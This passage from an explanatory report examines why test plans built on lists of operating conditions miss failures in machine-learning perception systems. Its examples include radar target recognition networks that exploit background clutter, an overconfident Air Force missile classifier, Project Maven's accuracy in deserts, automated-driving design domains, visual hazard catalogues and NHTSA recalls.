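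Averaging over all 40 vehicles would give a score of about 54%, because the 30 well-covered ones scored 69%. Combinatorial coverage would flag the ten missing pairs of vehicle and angle if the contractor supplied the training records, but it would not show that a missing pair can be worse than a missing level. In use, the network could mistake an enemy vehicle for a friendly one.

### Recognizing vehicles from the ground around them

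Clutter is radar engineers' term for the echoes from the ground around a target. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods were scoring well on MSTAR by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the vehicle correctly over 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

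Shaya repeated the test with the modern CNN. He set the pixels in a square around each vehicle to zero, in both training and testing, so that the images contained no vehicles. For comparison, he trained other networks on the square alone.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle square only | Background only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard condition | 99.1% | 98.5% | 73.3% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
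| ATRNet-STAR, new images from training scenes | 96.8% | 94.7% | 75.6% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, scenes not in training | 22.8% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR background test, the blank square removed the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128-pixel image and left a frame 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle type nearly three-quarters of the time. In ATRNet-STAR, vehicles are not always centred, so the position of the blank square might have revealed the class, but a network given only that position scored 5.2%.

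These scores show that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Belloni and colleagues tested that more directly by masking parts of the images given to a trained classifier. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% with the background clutter masked and to 27% with the target masked. Masked images look unlike the training images, which may explain part of both drops.

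Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values to divide the credit for a network's score on the correct class among the target, its radar shadow and the clutter in each MSTAR image. They treated these regions as the factors and replaced missing regions with faint noise. Clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit in eight networks, and more than the target in four of them. Of the eight, a ConvNeXt relied most on clutter and least on the target, but it also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a tester choosing by accuracy would have selected it.

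Li and colleagues also investigated how the surrounding grass can help a network identify a vehicle. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation change its echo. As a result, the ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness differs between vehicle types and stays much the same from training to test. To check the effect of this ratio, they randomly rescaled the clutter in each image to keep the ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, which makes the target about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground. Less of the networks' output was then attributed to clutter. Networks with many adjustable weights still used it, evidently by its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

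Each vehicle probably stood on one patch of ground while the aircraft flew past at both 15° and 17°, though Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the link are not public. If so, the test images show the same grass as the training images, and the problem is the same as with the single wood, except that each type of vehicle has its own patch.

ATRNet-STAR's official split is random. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that random splitting would put them in both the training and test sets. The 90.8% and the 63.3% may therefore both be too high. Similarly, the same parked cars could appear in both halves of the driving data that Ponn and colleagues used.

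Pretraining on radar images did not stop the network from using the background to identify vehicles. In every training run, SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, was 4 to 6 points better than the CNN at identifying vehicles from the background alone, but it was no better on whole MSTAR images. The comparison covers only one network pretrained on radar images and one training recipe.

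### New scenes

The last row of the table comes from an official ATRNet-STAR test with new backgrounds. Networks are trained on images taken on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. The CNN's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. With everything outside the square removed, its accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, with gains in all three. The background had helped the network in the training scenes but misled it in the new ones. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) likewise found that a network trained on the target alone did better than one trained on whole MSTAR images.

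Removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, so most of the loss seems to have another cause, though some background may have survived the removal. The square is 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box is 45, so about two thirds of the square lies outside the box. The radar image of the vehicle itself may also change near walls and trees, which reflect the beam. And in training the network saw 29 of the 40 vehicles only on sandstone. Differences in training matter too. The published score for the same type of CNN on this test is 16.5%, six points below Shaya's, and the best published score is 33.6%.

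A factor list that included "scene" would have revealed the failure immediately if the testers had used a scene that was absent from training. Accuracy was similar in all three new scenes (20% to 24%), so the distinction that mattered was between familiar and new scenes. A list with levels such as "urban" and "woodland" would reveal the failure only if the test scenes happened to be new. The MSTAR list did include the site, under "collection", but its makers assumed that it did not matter. That assumption was reasonable for an algorithm that compares a vehicle's shape with a model, but wrong for networks that learn whatever separates the training classes.

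### The missile classifier

The best-known field case is an experimental target recognition program described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor with a nearly overhead view. "It actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time," Simpson said. The original report is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed in its news digest of 13 December.

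The 90% was the program's own confidence, though people often retell this as a fall from 90% accuracy to 25%. Simpson said that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions, though Defense One says that the program did well in them. He also did not say how many images the test used, or whether the 25% counted missed missiles, false alarms or both.

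The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we cannot tell from the result which one caused the failure. Gilmore criticized the same confounding in the Navy's rocket test. All three would normally be on a list of operating conditions, and a test designed to vary them separately would have caught the failure and found its cause. The radar results suggest that a change in angle alone could cause such a failure, since a 45° gap left Shaya's network with 26% accuracy, though that network had to choose among 40 vehicles. Simpson blamed the training data, which is Kahler and colleagues' fourth group of conditions.

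A test can catch misplaced confidence too. The score that Wise and colleagues proposed combines two quantities:

score = (E + (1 − D)) / 2

D is the chance that the program gives a real target a higher probability than a false one. To get E, the tester sorts the images into five equal groups by the probability the program reported, finds the difference in each group between that probability and the share of images that really were targets, and averages the differences. A lower E is better. A program that reported 90% for every image and was right for about a quarter of them would have an E of about 0.65, whatever its D. The Air Force had published this measure, with free software, nearly two decades before Simpson spoke.

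### Maven and the desert

Project Maven began in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI and grew into the Maven Smart System, which helps military commands identify targets. According to press reports in 2024, its recognition rate was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to the same reports, the training data came largely from deserts and the rate dropped in other environments, reportedly including snow.

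These rates are thinly sourced. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a magazine article on the system, recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the corps gave her an unclassified demonstration. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* reports that the same corps developed the system with commercial suppliers through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The figures therefore probably come from users who had helped to build the software rather than from an independent operational test. They also describe an earlier version of the system.

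The comparison with people is still useful because it shows that the images were readable. If analysts had also scored 60%, the images might have been poor. Because the analysts scored higher, the images contained information that the software did not use, at least if the analysts and the software saw the same ones.

It is hard to judge progress from a single accuracy rate without knowing the conditions in which it was measured. Trajectory Magazine's earlier *Operationalizing Project Maven* put the first algorithm's accuracy at about 80% a week after combat trials began. The software probably did not get worse between then and 2024. The objects, places and sensors were different, just as the mix of mines differed between the submarine's two minefields.

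Terrain and weather are on every operational list, and a test with "desert" and "snow" as levels would have shown the drop in average performance. But the list does not specify the conditions in the next theatre. GZERO Media (2026), introducing an interview with Manson, reports that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another. Meanwhile, Maven Smart System's role has grown. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (2026), published by the military's news service DVIDS, reports that the system has become a program of record, a formal acquisition programme.

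### Pentagon guidance on factors and data

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the testing of data sets, the models trained on them, and the systems that contain those models. It advises test teams to join a project early, while developers are still revising the model, and to help write testable requirements. It also explains the test frameworks of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which oversees the Pentagon's use of AI.

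The guidebook states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include sensitivity to small changes in input, the opacity of some models, the many dimensions of their parameter spaces and their dependence on training data, which together make it hard to generalize from particular tests. This is a fair account of why performance is hard to predict in new places or on individual images. It is too pessimistic about average performance, which a random sample estimates without bias however many factors influence it. But nobody can draw such a sample for a future war.

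The guidebook recommends formal methods, mathematical techniques for verifying a system's properties, as a complement to physical tests. But a proof requires a precise statement of the property, and "finds trucks in woodland" is hard to write as a condition on pixels.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' study for the Air Force, says that a model with no training images from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather. This is a good reason to compare a contractor's training conditions with the test plan, but the prediction is too certain. Temperature affects accuracy only by changing the image, and in Yang and Bos's tests, lidar detectors with no winter training found more cars as snowfall increased.

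The chapter also lists influences that build up slowly, such as changes in the landscape, dirt on a sensor and updates to a sensor's software. An operator drawing up a factor list could easily overlook all of them, and factors for weather and terrain would not capture a software update. Since models cannot reliably recognize unfamiliar data, the chapter describes several layers of defence. Developers test on held-out data, operational tests look for environmental effects that may call for retraining, and monitoring checks the system in service for falling performance. Monitoring matters most for conditions that nobody listed, though it has to estimate performance without the right answers.

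The Pentagon is already moving to systems for which a factor list is harder to write. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a study of AI agents rather than detectors, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that established test methods work only if testers can divide up or parameterize a system's behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, which will use such agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". A year earlier, the defense secretary had ordered deep cuts to the staff of DOT&E.

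## Operating-condition lists in automated driving

The radar researchers of the 1990s described their whole data set with about ten operating conditions. Engineers who build automated cars have written much longer lists for a similar purpose, to state where a system that relies on neural networks should work. Unlike an army, which can't choose where enemy vehicles will be, a company can keep its cars in one city, switch them off in fog, and then test them on the streets where they will drive.

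### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated system to work. The term comes from J3016, the vocabulary of driving automation issued by the engineering association SAE International. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes the definition from a related report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The definition covers "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent.

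Two later documents, PAS 1883 from the British Standards Institution (2020) and ISO 34503 (2023), sort these conditions into three branches.

| Branch | Example attributes | Closest military factor |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type, lane markings, junctions, tunnels, roadworks | Terrain |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, snow, fog, dust, lighting, height and direction of the sun | Weather, time of day |
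| Dynamic elements | Density and type of traffic, emergency vehicles, the car's own speed | Target type |

PAS 1883 grades rain in millimetres per hour, so a tester can match a level to a weather report. But an ODD only sets a boundary and does not describe how performance varies inside it. The table leaves out an object's size in the image and how much of it is hidden, two of the best predictors in the regression by Ponn and colleagues, because these change from second to second in every domain. An ODD therefore suits the claim about averages. A company can promise a miss rate for "daylight, dry, urban" and check it with a random sample of such driving.

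### Triggering conditions

A car can fail inside its operating domain even when every part works as built. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Its companion, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification or performance of a fault-free system is not good enough. ISO notes that this is particularly relevant to machine learning.

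In ISO's model, a triggering condition in the scene activates a weakness in one element, such as the camera's detector. The element produces a wrong output, which may cause the whole vehicle to behave hazardously. Harm follows only if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

A car operating in the domain "daylight, dry, urban" might follow a truck loaded with traffic lights on a clear afternoon, and its detector might report a row of signals hanging over the road and moving at 40 km/h. Or the car might brake for a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window. All three labels are correct in both cases, so a test plan based on them would put these drives in the same cell as thousands of uneventful ones. The domain sets the levels of the factors, and triggers like these are part of the variation within a cell.

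A trigger also depends on the system. The truck is a trigger only for software that accepts a traffic light without checking what it is mounted on, and retraining the network or comparing its detections with a map might remove the problem. A list of triggers is therefore specific to one version of the software, while a condition such as "dry" means the same for every version.

ISO divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. The examples are illustrative.

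| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Ordinary traffic that the tests cover | Low sun that engineers know will blind the camera |
| Unknown | Harmless oddities that nobody has thought of | The truck of traffic lights, before anyone has met one |

Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They look for unknown ones with simulations, long test drives and monitoring after release. ISO's goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk, and it asks developers to evaluate the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios they have not found.

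Random sampling allows such an estimate, as it does for detection rates. If cars drive n kilometres without an accident, the accident rate is below about 3/n per kilometre with 95% confidence. Three million kilometres without an accident would support a claim of fewer than one accident per million kilometres. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same and that the test kilometres are a random sample of future driving. Repeated drives over the same streets provide less evidence per kilometre because of the design effect.

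### An attempt to list every visual hazard

Engineers would rather find triggers before they cause an accident. In the most systematic attempt, *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues borrowed a method from the chemical industry called hazard and operability analysis. Analysts divide a plant into parts, choose parameters such as pressure for each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". They then ask what each combination could mean and what might go wrong.

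Zendel and colleagues divided computer vision into seven parts: the light sources, the medium the light crosses, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They paired 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. For example, "no" applied to an object's texture means a blank surface, on which an algorithm can't find matching points, and "more" applied to a lamp's intensity means overexposure. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the final list had 947 entries. At least three of the researchers covered each part, and they compared their results. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger estimated that the work took nine experts one year.

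They then used the list to check test data for stereo vision, which calculates distance from the differences between two cameras' images. Six experts judged 289 entries relevant, 552 irrelevant and 106 impossible to judge from the images. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained 76 of the 289 hazards, or 26%. Two collections of indoor scenes contained 57 and 34 of them. Most of the hazards they found involved too much or too little light, blank surfaces, or objects hiding one another. Many effects of the air, of the sensor, and of several light sources acting together appeared in none of the three collections.

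Analysts had read the general entries in different ways, so Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, wrote a more precise list of 117 hazards for stereo vision. They found 48 of these in a wider group of data sets and, after setting aside disputed cases, 50 in none. The missing hazards included a rainbow and an oil slick, along with a cloud of pollen, a cracked lens, and mud dried on one of the two lenses, all three of which a drone could easily encounter.

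The hazards do seem to raise error rates. In the first study, experts outlined them in the images, and the error rates of six stereo algorithms were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as in whole images. Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same error rate as whole images, so the size of the area was not the cause. This is some evidence that people can point to where in an image software is likely to fail. But the experts could see the images, which a test planner cannot, and none of the six algorithms was a neural network. The second study included a method that uses a neural network to compare patches of the two images, and images with hazards tended to be harder for it too.

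Zendel and colleagues did not consider their list final. The original had 947 entries, and *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) counts 1,470, of which 954 concern safety. Some of the growth may come from splitting old entries, but a nearly complete list would probably not grow by half. Hazards also occur together. The original entries form about 448,000 pairs, and *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns that testers who try to cover such a list systematically face a combinatorial explosion. Tests that cover several pairs at once reduce the number of images needed, but somebody still has to find or stage a scene containing each pair.

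The list's definition of a hazard limits it more than its length does. Zendel and colleagues define hazards as circumstances that cause a loss of information between the scene and the algorithm's output. This definition fits fog, glare, blur and mirrors, and the list includes a reflection that the software mistakes for a real scene. But the image of the truck carrying traffic lights loses no information before it reaches the network; it is sharp, and a person understands it at once. An imaginative analyst might think of this case by applying the guide word "where else" to the positions of objects, but nothing in the method makes that likely. Misleading backgrounds, such as those in the experiments of Zlotnikov and colleagues, are also hard to describe as lost information.

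Adding another sensor does not remove every listed hazard. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe an extension of the analysis to lidar that identified hazards affecting both cameras and lidar, such as reflective and transparent objects.

### Adding probabilities to the domain

A list of conditions does not include how often each one occurs, and a test with the wrong mix gives the wrong average. In Wiesbrock's example, a network that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test with nine cats for every dog, but would score 90.7% on the mix found in Germany. He therefore rejects measuring performance with tests that only cover combinations of conditions.

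His method starts with an ontology, a structured catalogue of the things that can occur in a domain and their properties. The ontology divides the domain into classes, and he gives each class a probability. There are too many probabilities to assign by hand, so an engineer specifies how common each property is and adds rules for how properties depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the class probabilities.

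Suppose it snows 10% of the time and is freezing 30% of the time. If the two were independent, 7% of the test scenes would show snow in above-freezing weather. Given the rule that snow occurs only in freezing weather, the algorithm produces 10% freezing scenes with snow, 20% freezing scenes without snow, and 70% above-freezing scenes without snow. The overall frequencies of snow and freezing weather stay the same. Wiesbrock applies this method to a simplified railway with tracks, signals, road crossings, stations and weather.

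The probabilities let testers draw representative cases and calculate how many they need:

n ≥ [z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate, p is the rate the engineers expect, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of a wrong verdict in each direction. If those risks are 5% and 10% and p is half of p₀, a p₀ of 1% requires about 2,400 tests. Wiesbrock mentions a system that should detect 99.9999% of people on the tracks, which would take about 24 million tests, each with a person on the tracks. So many tests are possible only in simulation.

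Simulation brings back the problem of within-cell variation. Wiesbrock's "uniformity hypothesis" is that engineers should keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is the same throughout each one, though he concedes that this is hardly possible systematically. His software then samples exact values evenly from each class. In one example, the class of "fast" vehicles covers speeds from 50 to 150 km/h. If real fast vehicles mostly travel at 140 km/h and the detector does worse at high speed, sampling evenly overestimates its performance. The rendering software determines how a forest looks, and no probability in the model describes that appearance.

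Wiesbrock also shows how an average can hide a higher risk to one group. A system that misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million would meet an overall limit of about one in 100 million if the two groups were equally common. He proposes testing each group separately, which works only for groups that someone has identified. He cites earlier experiments in which even rough probabilities gave better estimates than combinatorial designs, but he leaves a detailed test of the new method on an AI system to future work.

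### Data that only seem to belong

In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data instead of from driving scenarios. Engineers, not an algorithm, specify the parameters and their limits, then sort the data by whether they fall inside those limits and whether they should. The parameters may describe the environment, the aircraft's operation or the health of its systems. For cameras they include brightness, contrast and blur, which are closer to what a network receives than labels such as "clear" or "rainy".

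The example is a model for take-off, with a domain defined by altitude and by Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. Four of the categories matter most for a test plan:

- Nominal data lie inside the limits and belong there.
- Outliers lie outside the limits, although some should have been inside. Heavy cargo aircraft, for instance, can exceed the stated maximum speed during take-off.
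- Inliers lie inside the limits only because of an error, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000.
- Novelty data lie inside the limits only because the engineers left out a parameter.

In the example of novelty, the engineers omitted air temperature. At the same true speed, an aircraft has a lower Mach number in warm air than in cold air, so the model receives an ordinary-looking value and gives the wrong response. Similarly, a detector's test plan has no column for the tarpaulin on a truck, so every recorded condition is within limits even though the plan omits the one that matters.

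Kaakai and colleagues say that novelty data may be undetectable in operation, because if the system could recognize them, the engineers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. This is slightly too strong, since a monitor can react to unusual images without identifying what is unusual about them. Becker and colleagues built a monitor that did this for some degradations. Kaakai and colleagues suggest watching the model's output for impossible values. This could catch an absurd flight-control command, but not a detector's failure to see a truck, because an empty field is a possible output. Their main remedy is therefore a thorough search for parameters before release, and they don't report how well such a search works.

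### Recalls and investigations in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects in American vehicles and oversees recalls. Its cases include failures that the domain lists cover and others that they do not.

| Case | What happened | Condition on the lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Full Self-Driving, investigation opened October 2024 | Four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian | Yes |
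| Ford BlueCruise, investigation opened April 2024 | Two fatal crashes into stationary vehicles on highways at night | Partly |
| Waymo, recall of February 2024 | Two driverless cars hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle | No |
| Waymo, recall of June 2024 | A driverless car hit a utility pole in an alley | No |
| Waymo, recall of May 2025 | Driverless cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Partly |

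The Tesla case is evidence for short lists. Fog, dust and the position of the sun are all in the standard taxonomies, and a designed test that varied them could have measured the loss of performance. NHTSA asked whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly to it. Tesla requires a driver to supervise the system, so the driver's attention also matters.

Night is on every list, but it explains only part of the Ford case. According to NHTSA, the software was designed to ignore distant stationary objects at 62 miles per hour or more, to prevent unnecessary braking. In ISO's terms, this design choice is a weakness of the specification, and better recognition of parked cars would not fix it.

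Waymo attributed the tow-truck collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed pickup would move, because the pickup was at a different angle from the tow truck. Weather, road type and traffic density do not describe that mismatch. The second car hit the pickup minutes after the first. Cars that run the same software share its weaknesses, so a single trigger can cause every car that encounters it to fail.

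The pole was probably visible to the car's sensors. Waymo said the software had scored the damage from hitting it too low, so a list of visual hazards would not have helped. Chains are a more typical perception problem, because a thin object covers few pixels and returns few lidar points. A list of road structures may include gates, but a chain between two posts is easy to forget. A tester who recorded the number of lidar points on each object, the measure that mattered most in the snowfall study by Yang and Bos, would at least have known that chains were difficult.

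Nobody can calculate from these cases what share of perception failures the lists cover. NHTSA usually opens an investigation when several crashes have something in common, and a shared condition such as fog is easier to notice than an oddity that occurs once. Failures that cause no crash rarely reach the agency. A fair estimate would need a random sample of the objects a company's cars missed, with the conditions recorded for each.
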